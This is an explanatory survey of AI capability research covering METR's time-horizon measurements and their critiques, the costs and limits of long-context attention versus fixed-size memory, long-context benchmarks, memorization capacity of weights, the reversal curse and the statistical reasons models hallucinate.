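Critics in 2026 mostly accepted the rapid growth but questioned the horizons estimated for individual models. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the suite had few very long tasks and that the human times for these were more often guesses. The same month, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR warned that the results were becoming more sensitive to modelling choices.

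The human completion times used to calculate the horizons are a weak point. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of METR's 228 tasks had an expert's estimate instead of a valid measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that affects all tasks equally moves every model's horizon up or down together without changing the trend. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which might change the trend.

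Nguyen and Fithian also questioned whether the time a task takes humans measures its difficulty equally well at every length. They estimated the relation between time and difficulty from the data, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AIs. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This mainly changes the estimates for models of the GPT-4 era, and makes little difference for the strongest models in their data, which ends in May 2026. But they warn that difficulty could also level off or rise steeply among longer tasks, where a tenfold increase would again represent a different gain in ability.

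They did not dispute that the trend has been exponential so far. It is less clear whether it will continue. Moss found that four different growth curves fit METR's earlier data equally well but give very different forecasts.

### Tasks without quick feedback

The longest horizons come from tasks that a program can score. A commenter at Transformer, a news site about AI, argued that such tasks are unrealistic and that the leading companies train their models aggressively for them. Kwa and colleagues had some evidence for the first criticism. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the surroundings change during the task, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Agents struggled most when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information unprompted. However, performance was improving as quickly on the messier tasks as on the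 less messy ones.

The November update included tasks of this kind. One asked models to design AI evaluations, and another asked them to grade philosophical arguments. METR's researchers judged none of the evaluations useful, and the models graded the arguments worse than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, and that on coding and optimization tasks they usually match or beat the skilled people tested.

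Slow feedback hinders both training and error correction. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and a test suite can supply thousands in the time it takes to find out whether one research direction was worth pursuing. An agent doing such research also gets no failed test when it takes a wrong turn. For example, a flawed evaluation can run without errors and produce a plausible score, and its designer may discover only months later that it measured the wrong thing. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that horizons in companies' own work are far shorter than METR's, and slow feedback may be part of the reason.

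## Long inputs under full attention and under fixed-size memory

An agent that works for hours can produce a record of several hundred thousand tokens, and a test result near the start may determine what it should do near the end. Under full attention, the model stores vectors for every past token and can use all of them at each step, so it needs more memory and computation as the record grows. Under a fixed-size memory, the model uses each new token to update a store of constant size. This takes much less memory and computation on long inputs, but once the input is long enough, the model has to discard some information.

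### What full attention costs

When a model reads *n* tokens, each attention operation compares every token with itself and all earlier ones, for a total of $n(n+1)/2$ comparisons. That is about 500,000 for a thousand tokens and 500 billion for a million. Doubling the input roughly quadruples this work but doubles the work in the feed-forward networks.

The vectors at old positions don't change when new tokens arrive, because attention masks out later positions. The software can therefore store each layer's keys and values and reuse them for every new token. This store is the key-value cache, and its size in bytes is

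$$2 \times L \times H \times d_{\text{head}} \times b \times n$$

The factor of 2 is there because the cache stores both keys and values, $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of separate sets of keys and values in each layer, $d_{\text{head}}$ the number of entries in each key or value, and $b$ the number of bytes per entry. A model with 80 layers, 8 sets, 128 entries and 2 bytes per entry needs 327,680 bytes per token, or about 330 GB for a million tokens. The blog essay *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* gives a similar figure, 320 GB, for a model with 70 billion parameters. The weights of that model take 140 GB at the same precision. Each user with a different document needs a separate cache.

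A model of this kind may have 64 parallel attention operations, called heads, in each layer. The cache in this example is already much smaller than it would otherwise be because each group of eight heads shares its keys and values. Without sharing, the cache would take 2.6 terabytes. Long inputs also slow the model down. By a rough count of arithmetic operations, attention takes as much work per new token as the rest of this model once the input reaches about 53,000 tokens, and 19 times as much at a million.

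The same essay cites a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues that attention needs quadratic time unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a foundational conjecture in complexity theory, is false. That hypothesis and the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis were disproved in October 2026. The quadratic bound now needs a different assumption, but the disproof doesn't by itself provide a faster method.

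### One unit of attention, shared a million ways

The shares that softmax assigns always add up to 1, so a longer input leaves less for each token. This is attention dilution. Suppose one token among *n* is relevant, and its score is higher than all the others by the same amount $\Delta$. Its share is

$$\alpha=\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+(n-1)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha\ge 0.9 \;\text{ requires }\; \Delta\ge\ln\bigl(9(n-1)\bigr)$$

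The lead must be 9.1 at a thousand tokens and 16 at a million. A model that had learned a lead of only 9.1 would give the relevant token less than 1% of its attention at a million tokens. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that the lead must also grow logarithmically when several tokens are relevant.

A trained model can't produce arbitrarily large attention scores. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) showed that if the weights and vectors have bounded size, attention must eventually spread out as the input grows. For example, if all scores lie between −8 and 8, one token's score can exceed the others by at most 16, which is enough to keep 90% of the attention on that token in inputs of up to about 987,000 tokens.

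The required lead grows so slowly with input length that 25 would be enough for eight billion tokens. The greater difficulty is that irrelevant tokens don't all score equally low. Suppose the right clause in a million-token file of contracts leads most of the text by 16, but 100 similar clauses trail it by only 2. Its share of the attention then drops to about 7%.

Near misses of this kind were common in an experiment that Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues report in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026). They trained a small model (0.6 billion parameters) on contexts of 256 documents to name the document that best answers a question. The model chose correctly 95.8% of the time with 500 documents (about 45,000 tokens), but 0.2% of the time with 10,000 documents (about a million tokens). In one layer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01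 as the collection grew.

The researchers restarted the position numbering at each document, so no position number fell outside the model's training range. This makes dilution a more convincing explanation. Individual attention heads also continued to rank the right document first more often than the model named it, so the model failed to use some of the information it had.

One remedy was to multiply the scores by the logarithm of the number of documents, *N*. A lead of 1.5 then becomes $1.5\ln N$, and since $e^{1.5\ln N}=N^{1.5}$, the right document's weight grows faster than the number of competitors. This change, together with a rule that let some layers attend to only part of the collection, raised accuracy at a million tokens from 0.2% to 20.0%. The questions were hard even for a conventional search system built from the same small model, which scored 20.2%. *Long-Context Generalization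 with Sparse Attention* proposes replacing softmax with a function that gives low-scoring tokens exactly zero weight, so that *k* relevant tokens can each keep a share of $1/k$ at any length.

Softmax attention weights must sum to one, even when no token is relevant. Models learn to put the excess weight on the first few tokens, which researchers call attention sinks. *FocuSFT* (2026) found that after ordinary fine-tuning, only 13.5% of attention in a 4,096-token agent transcript went to the content of the context. A training method designed to counter this raised the figure to 41.4%.

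### Positions the model never saw in training

Early transformers learned a separate vector for each position, so a model trained on 1,024 positions had no vector for the 1,025th. Many current models instead use rotary position embedding, which groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The rotations affect the dot product of two pairs only through the difference between their angles, so the attention score reflects how far apart the tokens are, wherever they occur.

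A model may still fail on texts longer than those it was trained on, because some pairs rotate very slowly. A pair that turns by 0.0001 radians per token covers only 0.4 radians in a 4,096-token training text but 10 radians in a text of 100,000 tokens. The longer text therefore produces angles that did not occur in training.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, compared several position encodings by training small transformers to copy strings of up to 50 tokens and testing them on strings of up to 1,000. On long strings, rotary embedding did much worse than either no position encoding or ALiBi, which lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance. A model without position encoding can still get some order information from the masking of later tokens. In the best design, some heads attended only to the last few tokens and others to all preceding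 tokens, and it copied strings of 1,000 tokens almost perfectly. Changing the encoding alone removed most of the failure, so this is another learnability limit.

Developers now usually extend a context window by slowing the rotations, so that long distances produce angles within the range the model has already been trained on, and then training it further on long texts. Mohsin and colleagues attribute some of the remaining weakness to how rarely the most distant positions occur in training texts.

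Models of 2023 also used information in the middle of their input much less well than information near the beginning or end. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* puts the loss for material in the middle at 20% to 30%, and cites a proof by Chowdhury that the bias exists before any training. A plausible reason is that every later position can read the first tokens, while the most recent tokens have the shortest path to the output. Training can evidently overcome the bias, since in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a test with eight similar items scattered through 256,000 to 512,000 tokens.

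### Advertised and usable context

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a context window of a million tokens for that model. This is the amount of text the model can accept, and it doesn't measure how well the model uses that text. Developers used to demonstrate how well a model used long inputs with the needle-in-a-haystack test, which places one out-of-place sentence in a collection of essays and asks the model to retrieve it. RULER, a set of thirteen tasks described in *You don't need long context* (2026), adds multiple needles, chains of variables to follow and words to count. According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), frontier models had largely saturated RULER too by October 2026.

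A model can score well on such tests and still do poorly on other retrieval tests. Gollapudi and colleagues also ran their million-token retrieval test on MSA-4B, a larger model whose developers had reported near-perfect needle scores, and the model found the right document 16% of the time.

Newer tests require the model to distinguish, combine or apply what it finds. In the eight-needle version of MRCR, for which OpenAI published the Astra scores, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one. In GraphWalks, the model receives a long list of links between nodes. Agentpedia summarizes the results reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5. *LongSocialBench* (2026) contains questions about long online discussions, and *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) tests how well agents follow instructions in a long context.

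| Test | Task | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, 512,000 to 1 million tokens | Reproduce one of eight similar replies | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% |
| GraphWalks Parents, 1 million tokens | Find every node that links to a given node | Claude Mythos 5 | 97.5 |
| GraphWalks BFS, 1 million tokens | Follow links outward, step by step | Claude Mythos 5 | 79.4 |
| LongSocialBench | Understand long discussion threads | Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.7% |
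| HANDBOOK.md | Follow long instructions while working | Claude Fable 5 | 36.2% |

GraphWalks results are F1 scores out of 100, which penalize both missing nodes and wrong ones. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 73.8% on the same MRCR test, so models have quickly improved at finding and distinguishing items.

The two GraphWalks rows are the most informative comparison because they use the same model and input length. Finding a node's parents takes one search through the list, while following links outward takes several, each depending on the results of the last. Mythos 5 scores 18 points lower on following links than on finding parents. Its link-following score was higher, 91.1, at 256,000 tokens, so input length and the number of dependent steps evidently both affect performance.

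*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found something similar by keeping its synthetic inputs at 128,000 tokens and making the questions harder. GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several of the basic versions, but every model's performance fell sharply as the difficulty increased. The test limited answers to 16,000 tokens, which may have cut some of the reasoning short.

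The HANDBOOK.md score is low partly because the grading is strict and the agent also has to complete the task. When the benchmark came out in June 2026, every model passed fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and Fable 5 raised the best score to 36.2% soon afterwards. Written reasoning raised LongSocialBench scores by 6.7 points for Opus 4.7 but only 2.4 for GPT-5.

A scaffold can sometimes make a long window unnecessary. *Trained Agentic Context Management* fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter open model to divide documents among agents that each see at most 8,000 tokens. The system was tested on OOLONG, which requires classifying many small items in a long document and totaling the results. It matched GPT-5.4 reading everything at once on documents longer than 40,000 tokens, but did worse on short ones. Counting suits this method because the agents can work on separate parts and add up their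 results. The method would help less with finding a contradiction between two distant passages that look harmless on their own.

When an agent's work is too long for its context window, the window acts as a fixed-size memory. OpenAI acknowledges that compaction can omit details such as why a fix failed. Astra can therefore keep notes across windows and search the full text of earlier ones in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This preserves the details, but the agent still has to identify when it needs them.

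### What a fixed-size memory must discard

State-space models such as Mamba update a fixed set of numbers, the state, after each token and predict the next token from the state alone. Linear attention is similar, with a matrix as the state. A sliding window keeps ordinary attention but limits it to the last few thousand tokens. All these designs use the same amount of memory for a million tokens as for ten thousand.

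Jelassi and colleagues give a simple proof of what a fixed-size state can't do. A state of *b* bits can take at most $2^b$ different values. If there are more possible strings than that, two of them must leave the model in the same state. It will then continue both in the same way, so it copies at least one of them wrongly. For random strings of *L* tokens from a vocabulary of size *D*, the chance of a perfect copy is at most

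$$\frac{2^{b}}{D^{L}}$$

A state of 1,000 numbers at 32 bits each holds 32,000 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries 15.6 bits, so the state has room for about 2,050 tokens. For a string only ten tokens longer, the chance of a perfect copy is less than 1 in $10^{46}$. More weights or more computation per token can't change this capacity limit, which doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. Ordinary prose is much easier to store than random tokens because it is predictable and can be compressed.

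However, the states of large models can be far bigger than this. A model with 60 linear-attention layers, each keeping 32 matrices of 128 by 128 sixteen-bit numbers, has a state of about 500 million bits, or 63 megabytes. In principle, that is enough to store 30 million random tokens. If such a model can no longer reproduce a telephone number after 5,000 tokens, the cause is not a lack of bits.

The likelier cause is the way the model writes to its memory. In the basic form of linear attention that Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, describe, the layer adds the product of each token's value and key to its matrix, and later reads the matrix with a query:

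$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\mathbf{v}_t\mathbf{k}_t^{\top},\qquad \mathbf{o}_t=S_t\,\mathbf{q}_t$$

Suppose the keys have two entries and the values are single numbers. The layer stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and 7 under (0, 1), so $S$ is (5, 7), and the query (1, 0) correctly returns 5. It then stores 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8), which adds (6, 8) to $S$ and makes it (11, 15). The same query now returns 11. Perpendicular keys don't interfere, but if keys have 128 entries, at most 128 of them can be mutually perpendicular. Beyond that number, new values start to corrupt old ones.

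Designers have two main ways to limit the damage. Many models shrink the whole state slightly at each step, so that old material fades. Newer models, such as DeltaNet, erase whatever the matrix returns for the new key before writing the new value. In the example, this full erasure would leave $S$ at (5.84, 8.12). The new key returns exactly 10, and the query (1, 0) returns 5.84, which is wrong but much closer to 5. Gated DeltaNet combines both methods.

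### Copying strings and searching a telephone book

To test whether these problems appear in practice, Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the Mamba models. When the models were trained on strings of up to 50 tokens, Mamba's accuracy dropped almost to zero as soon as the strings got longer.

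They then compared pretrained models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The Mamba models were slightly better than the transformers at predicting ordinary text. But the smallest transformer beat the largest Mamba model at looking up a number in a list of names and telephone numbers once the list had 70 entries. The largest Mamba model also failed every time to copy 300-token passages whose words had been shuffled. Its state had enough bits to hold such passages, so the counting argument doesn't explain the failure. The models are old and small, but the result shows that a model can predict ordinary text well and still recall its input poorly.

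The order of the question and the text matters a lot for a model with fixed-size memory. In another task, the model had to find a short sequence in a string and report what came next. The fixed-size models did badly on strings longer than those in training when the sequence came after the string, but did perfectly when it came first, because they could then ignore everything that didn't match. It is therefore better to give such a model the question before the document. A fixed-size state can also help a model track a single value that changes repeatedly, and Jelassi and colleagues cite work in which older recurrent networks did this more reliably than transformers.

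### Why hybrids keep some full attention

A hybrid model uses a fixed-size memory in most layers and full attention in the rest. If one in four layers of the 80-layer model described earlier used full attention, its cache for a million tokens would shrink from 330 GB to 82 GB. The compute needed for attention would still grow quadratically with input length, but it would be a quarter as large.

Wang and colleagues trained 72 models to find out how many full-attention layers a hybrid needs. The models had 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters and used six kinds of fixed-size memory, either alone or with one full-attention layer for every 3, 6, 12 or 24 others. More full attention markedly improved recall from long inputs but had little effect on ordinary language tests. Among the smaller models, the best version of each kind averaged between 43.6% and 45.6% on those tests, and the pure transformer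 averaged 44.4%. The researchers recommend one full-attention layer for every three to six others. They also found that the memory design that worked best on its own was not necessarily the best in a hybrid.

Released models have similar proportions. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* reports one full-attention layer for every three others in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and one for every seven in AI21's Jamba. A developer who chose the ratio using only the average error on short texts could easily include too few full-attention layers, because that error barely rises when recall gets worse.

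Two studies from November 2026 help explain how linear and full-attention layers divide the work in hybrids. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) traced retrieval and found that the linear layers encode which token is where, then build the query that the full-attention layers use for the lookup. Removing linear layers without accounting for this could therefore break retrieval even if all the full-attention layers remained. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that linear layers are good at tasks that depend on stored knowledge or very short contexts, but that attention is necessary for recalling input from more than a few hundred tokens back. Linear layers do learn such recall, but far more slowly. The paper predicts that even much longer training is unlikely to let them replace more than a sliding window of a few thousand tokens. This prediction is an extrapolation for now, though the paper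 outlines an experiment on hybrids that could test it.

The million-token scores of Astra and Mythos 5 don't show which design is better, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how their models' attention works.

### Repeated words and slips in copying

A transformer has its whole input available but can still continue from the wrong place when copying. A common mechanism for copying, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and outputs the token that followed it. In "the cat saw the dog", "the" comes before both "cat" and "dog", so matching "the" alone doesn't determine which to output. Matching a longer sequence reduces this ambiguity. Jelassi and colleagues found that their transformers matched about five tokens at a time, and that accuracy fell when a string contained the same five-token sequence twice.

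In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) asked whether pretraining on huge amounts of text removes such weaknesses. They used a theory that predicts which tasks a transformer can learn on short inputs and then perform on longer ones. A transformer should generalize this way if the task can be written as a program in C-RASP, a restricted programming language, and earlier experiments suggest that otherwise it won't. Such programs exist for copying a string without repeated tokens and for finding the token next to the first occurrence of a given token, but not for copying a string with repeats or finding the token next to the last occurrence. A transformer could express all four tasks, so the predicted limits concern learning.

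The pretrained models, versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 with 7 to 70 billion parameters, only partly matched the predictions. On strings of up to 50 tokens, they copied almost perfectly even when tokens repeated, but they were poor at finding the neighbour of a token's first occurrence, which the theory predicted would be easy. They were also better at finding the token to the right of a given token than the one to the left. The theory predicts no difference between the two directions, so this difference must come from training, where most text gives a model far more practice at continuing a sequence than at reversing it.

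The predicted weakness did appear when the researchers had the models copy longer passages, about 500 tokens of randomized Lorem ipsum, the mock Latin designers use as filler. Nearly all the errors started at tokens that were followed by something different elsewhere in the passage. The same models copied extracts from recent scientific papers perfectly, probably because the meaning helped them keep their place, which is help that software identifiers and DNA sequences don't provide.

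Finally, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of up to 200. The left-right difference largely disappeared. Accuracy stayed perfect on every task with a C-RASP program and fell on every task without one. These results fit the theory well, but they come from a single old model, and the limit applies only to inputs longer than those in training. Veitsman and colleagues leave open whether the limit matters for models trained on very long contexts. They suggest having the model use a program to copy the text when an exact copy is essential.

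### Which texts a prompt can produce

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, presented at the ICML conference, applied a counting argument to transformers themselves. They call a sequence accessible if some prompt makes the model produce it when the software always takes the most probable token. The prompt can consist of any vectors, not only those that stand for real tokens. A model has finite precision, so it can distinguish only a finite number of prompts of a given length, and each prompt leads to one output. If vectors have *d* entries of size at most *r*, and the model can't distinguish values closer than $\varepsilon$, then a prompt of *m* vectors can produce at most

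$$\left(1+\frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

different sequences. There are $|V|^n$ sequences of *n* tokens from a vocabulary of size $|V|$. Once *n* is large enough for this number to exceed the bound, some sequences become inaccessible, and each further token divides the largest possible accessible share by $|V|$. For instance, if a vector has 1,000 entries with 16 distinguishable values each, it holds 4,000 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 16.6 bits, so one such vector can determine at most about 240 arbitrary tokens, and two vectors about 480.

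To test this, the researchers kept the weights fixed and searched for one to five prompt vectors that would make a model reproduce a given text exactly. This usually worked up to a certain length and then failed abruptly. For Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, that length grew nearly in proportion to the number of vectors. The length was greater for passages from books than for random tokens, which are harder to compress. Even after the researchers refined it, the theoretical maximum was too high by a factor of 4.6 to 10.8 across seven models, which is still quite accurate for a prediction based only on the geometry of the vectors.

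This result hardly restricts ordinary copying, because the prompt contains the whole text and so grows with the output. Meyer and colleagues therefore also prove that, for prompts of any length, a transformer can produce only a finite number of sequences. The proof assumes that a model can distinguish only finitely many mixtures of vectors, however long the prompt. They link this theorem to a second experiment, in which they fine-tuned models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens. Accuracy was near 100% on short strings but dropped abruptly beyond a length that differed between models.

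The theorem is a poor explanation for that drop. Its threshold contains the factor $(1+4r/\varepsilon)^d$. Even at a very coarse precision, with $r$ equal to $\varepsilon$, a model with 1,000-entry vectors would reach the threshold only at a length with almost 700 digits. The researchers did not check how close this bound is to the lengths at which models fail. Their models were trained only on short strings and failed at lengths that fit within an ordinary context window. This looks much more like the learnability problem that Veitsman and colleagues studied. Training the same models on strings of 500 tokens would help distinguish the two explanations, because the length at which they fail should change if the limit comes from training but not if it comes from numerical precision.

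## Facts stored in the weights, and invented ones

A model can look up the exact words of a document in its prompt, but not those of its training text. After training, only that text's effect on the weights remains. Without a search tool, the model has to answer the question about Chopin's father from the weights alone, and it can produce a plausible date even if the right one isn't stored there.

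### How weights can hold a fact

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) explains that researchers often describe feed-forward networks as key-value memories. Each row of the network's first matrix is a key that has a large dot product with vectors containing a certain pattern, such as the mixture of "Chopin" and "father" that attention has combined. Setting negative entries to zero switches off the rows that don't match. For each row that does match, the second matrix adds a fixed vector, which in this case makes "Nicolas" more probable. Real networks, however, usually spread a fact over many rows.

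*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) built such a memory directly, instead of training it, and showed that it can work. With the memory frozen inside it, a one-layer transformer learned to find a key among junk tokens and output the matching value. But facts can also be stored outside the feed-forward networks. In a 2024 paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that models without feed-forward networks stored nearly as much per weight as models with them.

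Models learn facts by repetition. Each training sentence about Nicolas Chopin's birth adjusts the weights so that the model is slightly more likely to give the year as "1771". Other sentences then change the same weights, so the model may retain little of a fact that comes up only a few times.

### Two to four bits per parameter

To measure how much information a model can store, Allen-Zhu and Li invented people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. Because the details were random, their information content can be calculated exactly. A date chosen from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years takes 16.0 bits, a city from a list of 200 takes 7.6, and all five details take 46.6. The researchers trained models of many sizes on biographies of these people, then used each model's accuracy in predicting the details to calculate how much it must have stored at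 least.

The models stored about 2 bits per parameter (per weight) when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when it presented each fact 100 times. At 2 bits, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, enough for the five details about each of 300 million people, not counting the bits needed for their names. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

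Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences of tokens to measure how much they could store (*How much do language models memorize?*). A model that predicts a sequence well can be used to encode it in fewer bits, and since random data has no patterns, any saving must come from memorization. The saving grew with the amount of data and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so nearly all the extra bits went unused.

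Both figures come from favourable conditions. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven out of eight training tokens were junk, capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell twentyfold. Marking the useful text, as a web address marks a Wikipedia page, reduced the loss to twofold. They also found that storing the weights in 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but storing them in 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter, so a heavily compressed copy of a model may hold fewer facts than the original.

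Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute the idea that a model's capacity grows only in proportion to its size. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts, tuned the training far more thoroughly than earlier studies had, and showed the models each fact up to 40,000 times. The vector width needed to memorize all the facts grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

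However, they count the table of token vectors separately, and in their data every person or thing has its own token. A real language model can't have a token for everyone mentioned in its training data. For *N* facts, the table grows roughly as *N* log *N*, as does the information in *N* random facts, so the number of bits per parameter seems to stay roughly constant when the table is included.

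### Which facts go missing

Li tested models on real facts, using 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size raised the score by about the same number of points. Newer models did not score significantly better than older ones of the same size, although they reason much better. Li's explanation is that better training can compress skills but not arbitrary facts. The relation between size and score is probably less neat than it looks, because Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model answered and a stronger one missed. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably name the field and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

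Such gaps in the largest models are more likely to come from seeing a fact too few times in training than from lack of space. The year an institution was founded takes about 9 bits, so a trillion parameters at 2 bits each have room for more than 200 billion founding years, again ignoring names. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) found that infrequent facts are hard to memorize. It estimated that storing Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Basareh and colleagues point out that the study's own results kept improving up to about 1,000 passes.

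A model may also fail to produce a fact that its weights contain. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared 13 models and found that the best, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts tested. Yet they failed to recall 26% to 34% when answering directly, and 11% to 12% even after written reasoning. Failures were more common for less popular facts. For facts like those tested, letting a model reason before it answers would probably help more than making it larger.

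A model's weights contain no information about events after the training cutoff, the date at which the training text ends. Suppose the text ends in June 2026 and the Exponential Time Hypothesis is disproved that October. If asked about the hypothesis, the model will probably describe it as a standard assumption. Training on later text won't correct this at once, because papers that rely on the hypothesis will outnumber reports of its failure for some time. The training text is also likely to have little about the months just before the cutoff, since people go on writing about events for years.

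### A fact learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. They fine-tuned models on facts about invented celebrities, which they made by randomly pairing names and descriptions written by GPT-4, according to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024). One set of sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and another set, about different people, put the description first. Models that had learned a fact with the name first couldn't give the name when asked, for example, who directed the film.

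The result was similar for real celebrities. Asked to name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, GPT-4 was right 79% of the time. Given the parent and asked to name the celebrity, it was right only 33% of the time.

The key-value picture helps explain this. Training on the sentence about Barrington makes the network give the film a higher probability when her name appears. The film's title is a different key, and that sentence doesn't train a response to it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the problem partly to the training objective. The reversal curse is a learnability limit, because a model trained on the fact in both orders can answer both questions. A model can also reverse a fact in its prompt, where attention can reach either half.

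Famous facts appear many times in both orders, but rare ones may appear in only one, so adding more internet text doesn't remove the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, with names kept intact. This greatly improved performance on reversed questions. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that direction still affects recall in the models it tested, and that written reasoning recovers many of the missing answers. The model could plausibly do this by listing likely celebrities and checking each one's mother, which turns a backward question into several forward ones.

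### Why a well-trained predictor invents facts

A missing fact would do little harm if the model responded with "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical explanation of why models instead produce plausible falsehoods, usually called hallucinations. The explanation starts from a simpler task, telling true statements from false ones.

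Take all plausible statements of the form "X's birthday is D". Let $V$ be the set of valid ones and $E$ the set of errors. A test presents true statements half the time, as often as each occurs in the training text, and random errors the other half. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "true" whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. The theorem is

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

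Here $\text{err}$ is the share of false statements among those the model generates, and $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is the share of test items it gets wrong. $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of real text that consists of those statements.

Suppose the model gives some true statements too little probability, so they fall below the threshold. If $\delta$ is zero, the model's total probability below the threshold still has to match the share of real text there. The model must spread that probability over statements that are almost all false, since each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one. It therefore generates false statements about as often as real text contains the true ones it missed. The factor of 2 is there because true statements make up only half the test.

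Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because if the model gave the more likely statements too much or too little total probability, simply rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions. This argument doesn't depend on the model being a transformer or writing one token at a time.

### A worked example with birthdays

Birthdays have no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has never read. The singleton rate, the share of birthday statements about people whose birthday appears only once in the training text, gives an estimate of how often it will have to try. If the text contains 100 million birthday statements and 20 million of them are about such people, the singleton rate is 20%.

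Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the chance that the next statement will be about someone new. Here, 20% of the statements are about people who appear nowhere else in the collection, so a statement picked at random would have had a 20% chance of introducing someone new if it had arrived last. The next statement from the same source should have about the same chance. A calibrated model has to spread its guesses about a new person's birthday over 365 dates, and 364 of them are wrong. Its expected error rate on birthdays is therefore about 0.20 × 364/365, or 19.9%.

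The formal bound for *N* statements subtracts some corrections:

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;0.20-\frac{2}{364}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}-\delta\;\approx\;0.18-\delta$$

With a million statements instead of 100 million, the guarantee would drop below 8%. The model may have memorized every birthday that appeared exactly once in its training data. These singletons matter because they indicate how many people were missing from that data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, proved an earlier version of this bound that did not include prompts or the option of declining to answer.

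A model can avoid false statements about unfamiliar people by saying "I don't know" about all of them. But it then stops imitating its training text, so $\delta$ is large and the bound no longer rules out an error rate of zero. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and declines everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. Later training can move a model away from imitation, and GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning than before.

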